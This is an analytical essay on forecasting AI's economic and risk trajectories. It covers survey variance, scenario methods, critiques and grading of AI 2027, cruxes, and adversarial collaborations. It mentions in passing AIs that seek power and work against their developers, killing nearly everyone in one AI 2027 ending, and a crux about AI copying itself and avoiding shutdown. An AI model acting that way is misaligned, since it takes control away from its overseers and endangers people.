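2. A and B disagree about growth given the pace of progress. The variance between them is 0.8 × 0.2 × (8 − 6)² = 0.64 if progress is rapid and 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.4 − 2)² = 0.04 otherwise, and the weighted average of these is 0.19.
3. Each is unsure whether progress will be rapid, which matters because growth differs by 5.36 points between the scenarios. For someone who gives rapid progress a probability *p*, this contributes *p*(1 − *p*) × 5.36². The average for A and B is 4.74.
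4. A and B disagree about whether progress will be rapid. Each is 15 points from the average of 25%, which contributes 0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65.

In this example, disagreement about progress is more than three times as important as disagreement about effects. Among the economists in the real survey, disagreement about effects is more important.

| Source of variance in forecasts of GDP growth | A and B | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 |
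|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth, given AI progress | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth, given AI progress | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Own uncertainty about AI progress | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance in economists' growth forecasts comes from the typical economist's own uncertainty, which is large compared with the differences between economists. Where economists do disagree, it is almost entirely about what AI would do to the economy. The same pattern holds for AI experts and for the other outcomes. Disagreement about AI's effects accounts for a larger share of the variance in economists' forecasts of employment in 2050, at 40%.

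Tom Cunningham reached the opposite conclusion in a 2025 review of growth forecasts, which Karger and colleagues quote: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." In his view, people accept much the same economic logic but disagree about whether transformative AI will arrive.

The arithmetic suggests how both could be right. In the fourth step above, the contribution of disagreement about progress is

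$$\operatorname{Var}(p)\times d^2$$

where *p* is each person's probability of rapid progress and *d* is the difference that rapid progress makes to expected growth. For A and B, *d* is more than 5 points. The economists' answers imply that it is only about 1 point. When people think that rapid progress would change growth so little, their disagreement about its probability can't matter much, however wide it is. If *d* were 10 points, the same spread of probabilities would contribute a hundred times as much variance and would outweigh today's disagreement about effects. Cunningham's review includes industry forecasts well above those of the survey's AI experts. The two studies may therefore be describing different groups of people, and the survey result is safest as a statement about the sort of expert who answered.

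Karger and colleagues acknowledge another reason for caution, which is that their scenarios are ambiguous. Each scenario combines software, research and robots. If one economist imagines rapid progress with capable robots and another imagines it without them, their growth forecasts may differ because they have different AI in mind, but the method would count the difference as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think the effect is small, because most respondents who departed from the descriptions assumed the same thing: faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics.

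That answer is more convincing for 2030 than for 2050. The scenarios stop in 2030, so two people who both assume rapid progress until then may still disagree about AI progress over the next 20 years, and the method counts that as disagreement about effects too. The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, which hides any disagreement about how likely each one is. This matters less, because economists expect growth in 2030 to differ by only 0.6 points between the two. Separating them would probably shift less than two points of the variance from one kind of disagreement to the other.

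If the survey result is right, news about AI capabilities should change growth forecasts only a little. On average, economists gave slow progress a 38.6% probability, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14%. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 in those scenarios were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. Weighting the forecasts by the probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their overall forecast. If the proofs of 2026 persuaded them to raise the chance of rapid progress to 50% and shrink the other two in proportion, their growth forecast would rise only to 2.8%. They would also be less sure of it, because the standard deviation of their pooled forecasts is about 1.5 percentage points overall but 2 points if progress is rapid.

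## What detailed scenarios can and cannot show

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for readers to argue with each step, whereas a growth forecast for 2050 leaves out the events that would produce the growth. The best-known AI scenario drew almost a million visitors to its website within weeks, although its writers thought most of its details were individually unlikely.

### How people build a scenario

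Scenario writers usually begin with facts that readers already accept, such as how much companies spend on chips. They then add a chain of events, each making the next more likely. Where a single decision could send events in different directions, they pick one path or write several.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and did it all again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments, and on comments from more than 100 readers. In the story, a fictional company called OpenBrain builds AIs that speed up its own research, and during 2027 it goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence. The story splits when OpenBrain and the US government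 must decide whether to keep using an AI that shows signs of working against them. In the "race" ending they keep using it and it eventually kills nearly everyone, while in the "slowdown" ending they rein it in.

*AI Scenarios 2030*, by the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), combines six "critical uncertainties" (very important factors that are hard to predict) in different ways to get five contrasting futures. Even if each factor had only two possible settings, there would be 64 combinations, so five scenarios can illustrate the range of futures but can't cover it.

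Writing a scenario is a good way to test whether a set of beliefs fits together. For example, the economists in Karger and colleagues' survey forecast that if AI progress is rapid, the economy will grow far more than household income. Anyone writing that scenario would have to explain where the rest of the money went. Scenarios also show what would have to happen before an outcome, and therefore what to watch for. In *AI 2027*, AI has to speed up AI research a lot before superintelligence can arrive, so the lack of a speed-up would show early that events were not following the scenario.

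But a coherent story can still be unlikely or even impossible. It may seem coherent only because its writers overlooked an obstacle.

### Why detail persuades

For any two events A and B,

$$P(A \text{ and } B)=P(A)\times P(B\mid A)\le P(A)$$

Each detail a writer adds to a scenario therefore lowers its probability or leaves it unchanged. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge the more detailed description to be more probable. They described a woman called Linda, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about social justice as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second, which can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

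Professional forecasters made the same mistake. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the break alone and 0.47% for both events. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by giving it a cause, and a good scenario gives each step a cause in the same way.

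The error depends partly on how the question is worded. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When they asked how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25% made the error. A reader of a scenario can do the same by imagining 100 futures and asking how many of them include each step.

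In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the *AI 2027* team wrote down what they thought most likely on the high-level questions and then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For example, the AIs in the story come to value things like power and resources for their own sake, which Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. If the story had five independent details at 20% each, the chance of all five being right would be about 1 in 3,000, so the story as written would almost certainly be wrong. But most of those details could change without affecting its main claim, that AI soon automates AI research and then advances very fast, so it makes more sense to give a probability to that claim than to the whole story.

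### Tetlock's scenario experiments

Corporate planners often recommend scenarios to counter narrow thinking. Tetlock tested this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by having forecasters work through stories about the futures of Canada and Japan. Thinking about each possibility in detail made it seem more likely, but the forecasters did not lower the probabilities of the others to match. Their probabilities for a set of outcomes, only one of which could happen, then added up to more than one.

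In an invented example of this effect, someone gives a 60% chance that Canada stays as it is and a 40% chance that it changes fundamentally. They then read three different stories of fundamental change and judge each one 25% likely, but lower the chance of no change only to 50%. The total is now 125%. Dividing each figure by 1.25 brings the total back to 100%, but the chance of fundamental change has risen from 40% to 60%, even though the person has learned nothing new about Canada.

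The exercise did the most harm to the forecasts of people Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas and were normally his better forecasters. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, found it easier to dismiss stories that did not fit. Open-mindedness usually helps accuracy, but here it led foxes to assign too much probability to too many futures. A policymaker who reads five AI scenarios with an open mind could make the same mistake, and should at least check that the scenarios' probabilities add up to no more than 100%.

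### Multiplying steps and adding routes

Skeptics often point out how many things would have to go right for a dramatic scenario to come true. If an outcome needs ten steps, and each has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. But a dramatic outcome can also be more probable than any single route to it. If five independent routes lead to it and each has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

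Both results change if people estimate each step or route on its own and the estimates are not independent.

| Estimates made separately | If independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten necessary steps at 90% each | 35% | 0% | 90% |
| Five alternative routes at 10% each | 41% | 10% | 50% |

The chance that all ten steps succeed is 90% if they all fail in the same tenth of futures, and 0% if each fails in a different tenth. The chance that at least one of the five routes works is only 10% if they all work in the same futures. Steps in AI scenarios probably tend to succeed or fail together, since an AI good enough to design better chips would also be useful for designing better software. If so, multiplying separate estimates understates the chance that every step succeeds.

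Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy." He thinks it also happens because people hesitate to give any step 99%, even when it deserves it, and forget other ways of reaching the same outcome. Small errors at each step compound, so ten steps at 95% each give a combined chance of about 60%, while ten at 99% give about 90%. Yudkowsky's example is Nate Silver's 2015 list of six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. An even chance at each gave Trump a 1 in 64 chance of winning it, or about 2%. But a candidate who has cleared three hurdles is evidently stronger than he looked at the start. If the chances had instead risen from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, Trump would have had a 14% chance. His nomination doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Silver later admitted that the estimate had not come from a statistical model.

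Splitting a claim into steps tends to lower its estimated probability, while splitting it into the different ways it could happen tends to raise it, as Tetlock's forecasters found. Someone who wants a high or a low number can get it by choosing how to divide the question. A fairer procedure is to divide the question both ways, estimate each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and look for the cause if the two answers are far apart.

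### When "if" becomes "now"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann raised a different objection in *If and Then* (2007), an essay about the ethics of nanotechnology. He noticed that speculative arguments often begin with an "if", such as "if we could connect brains directly to computers", and continue with a "then" about the ethical problems this would cause. People soon forget the "if" and debate the problems as though the technology were on its way, which takes attention away from technologies that already exist.

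This confuses a conditional probability with an unconditional one. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of arriving and an 80% chance of causing mass unemployment if it does. The chance of mass unemployment by this route is 0.05 × 0.8, or 4%, but people who drop the "if" will argue as though it were 80%.

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that improbable futures can deserve attention when a lot is at stake. A 4% chance of a disaster may matter more than a 90% chance of a nuisance. She is right, but her reply requires people to remember that the chance is 4%, and Nordmann complains that they don't.

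*AI 2027* took its title from the year its writers thought single most likely for AGI, but their median dates were later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 45% in later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, newspapers including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post* later compared the old most likely year with new median forecasts, which exaggerated how far the writers had changed their minds. The scenario's title probably caused more of the confusion than the press did. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the scenario's website explaining that they did not know exactly when AGI would be built.

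Nordmann's objection weakens as evidence for the "if" accumulates. In 2007 nobody could measure progress towards the technologies he had in mind. METR has now tried to measure how much AI is speeding up research at one AI company, so the condition in *AI 2027* can be observed, at least in part.

### The timeline model behind *AI 2027*

The story came with five research supplements, including a model of when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do an AI researcher's coding at 30 times the speed and a thirtieth of the cost. The most thorough criticism of this model is *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by titotal (2025), a pseudonymous computational physicist.

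One version of the model starts from METR's time horizons, using the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. It gives about 40% probability to a "superexponential" curve, on which the horizon starts at 15 minutes, takes 4.5 months to double, and then takes 10% less time for each further doubling. The doubling times form a geometric series with a finite total:

$$4.5+4.05+3.645+\dots=\frac{4.5}{1-0.9}=45\text{ months}$$

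In the model, AI can do tasks of infinite length after 45 months. The formula for that date doesn't include the starting horizon, so the starting horizon hardly affects when the curve takes off. When a Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

The curve also hides a disagreement between the two main forecasters. One defines a superhuman coder as an AI that can complete tasks that take a human 1.5 months, while the other sets the horizon at ten years. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, those targets are about 10 and 16 doublings away, which take about 29 and 37 months on this curve. An eightyfold disagreement about what AI needs to be able to do therefore moves the date by only eight months.

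titotal accepts that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period but finds almost no evidence for this one. Two curves with three adjustable numbers each fit METR's data about equally well, but by 2030 one predicted an infinite horizon and the other a few months. Six different stories about the same data put superhuman coders anywhere from within a year to ten years away to never. The model's supposedly exponential alternative also accelerated, because the code added a separate boost for AI's help with research. In the writers' preferred version of the model, the forecasters had set a key date by judgement, although the write-up gave the impression that it came from a curve fitted to test scores.

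Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They admitted that a graph they had shared widely did not represent the model's typical output. But they argued that forecasters have to use judgement where data are missing, and that superhuman coders by 2027 remained a serious possibility. Lifland's revised model had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a 25–40% chance that such coders would arrive by the end of 2027.

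The critique is a strong reason not to treat the model as independent support for the date. The model mostly turned its writers' opinions into a graph, so a reader who already knew those opinions learned little from it. The critique is only weak evidence that the date was wrong, because a bad argument can have a correct conclusion. Publishing the code made the errors possible to find, but finding them took effort. The blogger who replied with *The practical value of flawed models* had already experimented with the code and distrusted the superexponential curve, but had missed many of the other problems.

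### How the predictions have done

Unlike most scenarios, *AI 2027* included enough numbers for someone to check its predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo did this themselves in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario.

| Measure | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
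| Leading company's annual revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its US rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Overall, the graders estimated that progress on the measurable predictions was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within categories first. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The faulty graph also affected the results. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph the public saw.

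The graders then used the score to adjust the dates. The scenario's takeoff begins about 21 months after its publication in April 2025 and ends after about 33. Dividing both by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which brings the dates forward to about August 2027 and December 2028. This method assumes that events will follow the same course as the scenario, only at a different speed. If they are going to diverge from it, for instance by reaching a plateau, the method can't show this until the divergence is visible.

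Most of the early correct predictions are also little help in judging which long-run view is right. Someone who regards AI as an ordinary but valuable technology could also have expected fast revenue growth and unreliable agents in 2025. None of these predictions concerned growth in the wider economy or people's well-being, because those effects come late in the scenario. Predictions about AI's contribution to AI research are more informative because rival views differ on it, and in February 2026 the graders found that contribution behind schedule.

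The scenario's predictions for 2026 had mixed results. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, thought that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The scenario's section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", had held up well. But it also had China merging its leading AI projects by mid-2026, and no such merger had happened. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, from August 2021, also got many things wrong, but it correctly predicted US limits on chip exports and $100 million training runs. That is some evidence of skill, but people listen to Kokotajlo partly because that scenario turned out well, and nobody has counted the similar scenarios that did not.

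Meanwhile, the writers' own forecasts moved later and then earlier. The table uses two milestones. An "automated coder" is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is an AI worth more to the company than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
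|---|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median is mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All the forecasters expect it in 2027 |

The April revision comes from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The November revision followed METR's estimate of how much progress at Anthropic had sped up. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027* on the measure that matters most to the story. This had less than a 4% chance under even the most aggressive version of their model, run less than three months before.

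A result that surprising is a reason both to doubt the model and to check the measurement. The figure of 1.7 is roughly 2 to the power 0.8, which combines METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up with its guess that AI caused 80% of it. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, and the same calculation would then give 1.2. Lifland and colleagues support the new date with several methods, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods use the same METR estimate or other figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, although the forecasters want companies and governments to do so. The METR estimate still makes the scenario's account of AI research more likely, but it doesn't show whether a takeoff in AI research would spread to the rest of the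 economy.

### A rival without a timeline

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as *AI 2027*. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, building useful products, persuading people and firms to adopt them, and, more slowly, changing organisations and laws so that adoption brings benefits. Each stage can only move so fast. A hospital can't let a model make treatment decisions just because it did well in an exam, since mistakes could kill patients and somebody has to be liable for them. They therefore expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if its methods improve quickly.

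The thesis that change will be gradual describes mechanisms rather than month-by-month events, so it avoids the conjunction problem but is harder to grade. *AI 2027* can miss a test score by ten points in a given summer, while most individual surprises are compatible with gradual change. Counting visible errors would therefore favour the vaguer claim.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why a middle ground between the two works is hard to find. The two teams disagree about whether AI research can advance far ahead of everything else at all, so a takeoff at half the speed wouldn't be a compromise. Yet the joint article by Kapoor and members of both teams contains more agreement than that suggests. Besides sharing near-term expectations, they agree that AI will be at least as important as the internet and that it may still fail at some routine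 tasks in 2029.

Their policy agreements may be more useful. Both teams think nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow human intentions, and that AI should not control critical systems by itself. They favour openness from developers, independent audits and governments that can track what companies are building. They also want governments to watch for a secret, self-reinforcing acceleration in AI research. People can support watching for that acceleration whether they give it a 5% or a 60% chance, so governments can adopt these policies before the two sides settle their dispute.

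### Scenarios for planning

In July 2026, the *AI 2027* team at AI Futures Project released *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that, unlike *AI 2027*, is a recommendation. In it, the US and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Alexander calls it a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

In the scenario, world GDP also grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70% a year, even with strict limits on AI and robots, according to a footnote quoted in a reader's comment under the announcement. The average person becomes about 200 times richer too, but only because governments pay everyone a "Citizen's Dividend", so flourishing in this scenario depends on a political decision as well as on growth.

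Later events are a poor test of a plan, because they may depart from it simply because nobody followed it. It is more useful to ask whether each step is feasible and what happens if one fails. One commenter on the announcement argues that the plan relies on unstated political assumptions, including that political leaders will have adopted the AI safety community's view of AI by 2028. The commenter adds that the plan leaves out a government takeover of the AI companies, which could appeal to voters. Another reader, in the *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, doubts that politicians will take such unfamiliar ideas seriously. If the plan needs ten steps to succeed, and each independently has a 90% chance, the chance that all ten succeed is about 35%, just as it would be for a prediction with ten such steps.

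Other planners use several scenarios to test one policy. *The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes five, ranging from a new "AI winter", in which progress and investment dry up, to an intelligence explosion. A government can ask how a retraining programme, for example, would perform in each. If the programme helps in four and does little harm in the fifth, the government can adopt it without knowing which future is coming.

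RAND's 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advises governments to spend less time debating exact probabilities and more time preparing for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle, especially those that nobody has prepared for. Military planners already take this approach to a possible war over Taiwan. The review also recommends that forecasters ask conditional questions, such as how AI progress would change under a different investment policy or a diplomatic agreement. Knowing that an event has a 20% chance of happening is of little use to officials who don't know whether they can change that chance.

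Planners can't ignore probability, because there are far more plausible disasters than any budget can cover. But they often need only a rough figure. If preparing for a scenario costs $1 billion and would halve a loss of $100 billion, it is worth doing whenever the chance of the scenario is above 2%. An expert who puts that chance at 10% and one who puts it at 50% should therefore both support preparing.

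The choice of scenarios can still bias the plan. RAND's review mostly assumes that AI investment and improvement will continue. It acknowledges that a long stagnation is possible and would change the strategic situation, but does not develop that case. A government that planned only for different speeds of AI progress would be unprepared if it had already spent the expected tax revenue and progress then stopped for a decade.

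## Near-term questions and bets as tests of long-run claims

To learn something before 2050 or 2100, people can look for a question that will be answered by 2030 and whose answer would change somebody's mind about the long-run dispute. Forecasters call such a question a crux. It helps only if the near-term event is connected to the long-run one. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* makes this point about forecasting tournaments, which can warn of a catastrophe only if the events that forecasters are watching lead towards it.

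### What a crux is worth

Let *p* be the probability that someone gives to a long-run claim, and *q* the probability that they give to a "yes" on the near-term question. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the probabilities they would give to the claim after a "yes" and after a "no". These numbers have to fit together:

$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

Nobody can expect the answer to move them in a particular direction, because then they should have moved already. But they can expect to move, and the expected size of the change is the value of the crux:

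$$V = q\,|p_1-p| + (1-q)\,|p_0-p| = 2q\,|p_1-p|$$

A likelihood ratio measures only how strongly an answer would count. *V* also takes into account how likely that answer is.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 60% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and Ben thinks there is a 5% chance. They consider two questions.

| Question | Person | Chance of "yes" | Belief after "yes" | Belief after "no" | Expected change |
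|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World growth above 15% in some year before 2030 | Ann | 1% | 100% | 59.6% | 0.8 points |
| | Ben | 0.1% | 100% | 4.9% | 0.2 points |
| US productivity growth above 3% a year in 2027–29 | Ann | 40% | 72% | 52% | 9.6 points |
| | Ben | 10% | 14% | 4% | 1.8 points |

A "yes" to the dramatic question would settle the argument, but both are almost certain the answer will be "no", so they should expect to learn almost nothing from it. Each should expect to learn about ten times as much from the duller question.

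A crux can inform both people without bringing them closer together. If Ann and Ben had both given the productivity surge a 25% chance, the answer would on average leave each of their beliefs unchanged, and the gap between them would average the same 55 points as now. They can expect to converge only if they disagree about the crux as well as the distant claim. They actually give the surge 40% and 10%, and a reasonable compromise is 21% (the geometric mean of their odds). The gap would be 58 points after a "yes" and 48 after a "no", so with a 21% chance of "yes" it would average about 50.

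Researchers often use a logarithmic version of *V*, because a move from 0.1% to 0.2% can matter more than a move from 15% to 18%. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define the value of information as the expected fall in uncertainty:

$$\mathrm{VOI} = H(p) - qH(p_1) - (1-q)H(p_0)$$

Here $H(x) = -x\log_2 x-(1-x)\log_2(1-x)$, which is 1 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. How the two questions compare depends on the measure used. On this one, the productivity question is worth only two to four times as much as the dramatic one, because a "yes" to the dramatic question would remove all uncertainty.

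### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find evidence that would change either side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023, as a follow-up to its tournament on existential risk. The institute published the results in 2024, and they appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. The dispute was about catastrophe, not growth, but this is still the most thorough attempt to tie a claim about AI in 2100 to questions about 2030.

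For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and helped come up with about 250 possible cruxes.

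Neither side moved much. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the political reaction to GPT-4 rather than the skeptics' arguments. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. Small shifts are also common in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in other adversarial collaborations, and only about 34% reported a change of belief.

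The table shows the groups' median answers for seven of the cruxes. The last two columns give each crux's value as a percentage of the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen.

| By 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: skeptics | Value: concerned | Value: skeptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
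| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0.00% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| The median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% | 0.29% | 0% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 5% | 0.25% | 0.22% | 0.01% |
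| US GDP grows by at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The most valuable crux for each side was whether people like themselves would change their minds. Skeptics would ignore alignment researchers changing their minds, so that crux would probably widen the gap between the two sides. The pair of disasters is a real example of a dramatic question that is worth little. It would raise the median skeptic's estimate thirteenfold, to 1.3%, but the median skeptic gives it a 1 in 400 chance, so the expected change is about 0.006 percentage points.

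The best crux for bringing the sides together was about AI that can copy itself. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with two participants, given the aliases Blake, a skeptic whose forecast is 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned participant whose forecast is 22.9%. If evaluators find such abilities, Yael's forecast would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would hardly change, widening the gap to about 30 points. If they don't, Yael's would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. Weighting the two cases by a compromise probability of 22% gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point below the current 22.7. Rosenberg and colleagues, who measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale, report a reduction of about 5%, to 21.48 points.

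This is partly a matter of logic. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that if one question could be expected to close most of a large gap, the two sides would probably disagree less already. Several cruxes together might close more of the gap, but participants didn't forecast combinations. The ranking is rough because each group had only 11 people, who spent no more than ten minutes on most questions.

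The project's forecasts of explosive growth bear most directly on AI's economic trajectory. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world GDP would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in some year by 2070. The median skeptic gave 2%, and every skeptic gave a lower chance than every concerned participant. Participants also disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Some of the eight reasoned that an economy growing that fast must have its AI under control.

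Both groups also thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 (90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned). They disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median concerned participant expected this in 2045 and the median skeptic in 2450, a difference that few questions about 2030 could test.

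### Which of those cruxes already look decided

The mathematics question looks decided. It covers the unsolved Millennium Prize problems and Hilbert's problems, and the Riemann hypothesis is on both lists. A panel only has to judge that prompts to an AI produced the key pieces of a solution, so the Clay Institute's waiting period doesn't apply. The skeptics had put the chance of this at 20%, higher than the concerned group's 10%.

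Yet in 2023 hardly anyone thought the answer would matter. The median concerned participant expected to put the probability of catastrophe at 20% after a "yes" and about 24% after a "no", while the median skeptic expected to put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. Participants may react differently now that it has happened, since a world in which AI proves the Riemann hypothesis is hard to imagine when making a forecast in ten minutes. But by their own forecasts, the 2026 result should have changed the debate about catastrophe very little.

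The GDP question, by contrast, is close to being settled as a no. If US growth averaged about 2.5% a year from 2024 to 2026, it would have to average about 5% for the next four years to bring the average for the whole period up to 4%. Both medians for the value of this question were also zero. Many participants didn't think growth had much to do with catastrophe, and some pointed out that the United States had grown by 4% a year in the late 1990s without AI.

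The valuable cruxes appear to be unresolved. The question about self-copying AI runs to the end of 2030 and requires evaluators to find all three abilities under realistic conditions, so an AI that only evades a shutdown would not settle it. The questions about whether researchers and superforecasters will change their minds can't be resolved until someone asks those groups in 2030.

### Do people with different timelines predict different things?

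The adversarial collaboration compared people at opposite extremes. Epoch AI has analysed a larger survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, recruited respondents mostly through its newsletter and X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040.

| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
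|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

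People who expected such machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. But neither group was much more accurate. On the AI research benchmarks, the later group's average score was 0.059 and the earlier group's was −0.014, on a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). The existential risk tournament also found no clear link between short-run accuracy and long-run views.

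Epoch AI suggests one reason the two groups need not differ much. Some people have long timelines because they expect slow progress on benchmarks, while others expect fast progress but doubt that benchmarks measure what matters. High scores would therefore undercut only the first reason for long timelines. Revenue may be a better test, because it depends on whether customers find AI useful. Even these enthusiasts underestimated revenue by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. But Epoch AI doesn't report how revenue forecasts differed by timeline, and nine out of ten people in the sample expect full automation by 2040, so it includes few skeptics.

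### Conditional trees

If the obvious questions make poor cruxes, forecasters can use a conditional tree to find better ones. They break a distant claim into a branching series of earlier events and give each branch a probability that assumes the events before it.

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2030. If it does, they give a 40% chance that robots will be building most other robots by 2040. They think explosive growth by 2060 has a 70% chance if both happen, 10% if only the research is automated, and 4% if it isn't. Their overall probability is 0.5 × (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 10%) + 0.5 × 4%, or 19%. In 2030 it will rise to 34% or fall to 4%, depending on whether AI research has been automated, so that question is a valuable crux. The robot question is worth asking only if it has been.

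In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) built trees of questions bearing on the claim that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for events that were at least 10% likely and would change their estimate of that risk a lot. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much the answer to each would change their own estimates. For comparison, the same eight judged ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms.

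Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The best tree question, regardless of when it resolves, was about AI causing large-scale deaths and governments failing to respond. It had 6.3% of the maximum value, while the best platform question had 0.28%. The comparison is a little unfair to the platforms, whose users mostly pick questions that interest them for their own sake. It also depends on eight people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which nobody can check until the questions resolve.

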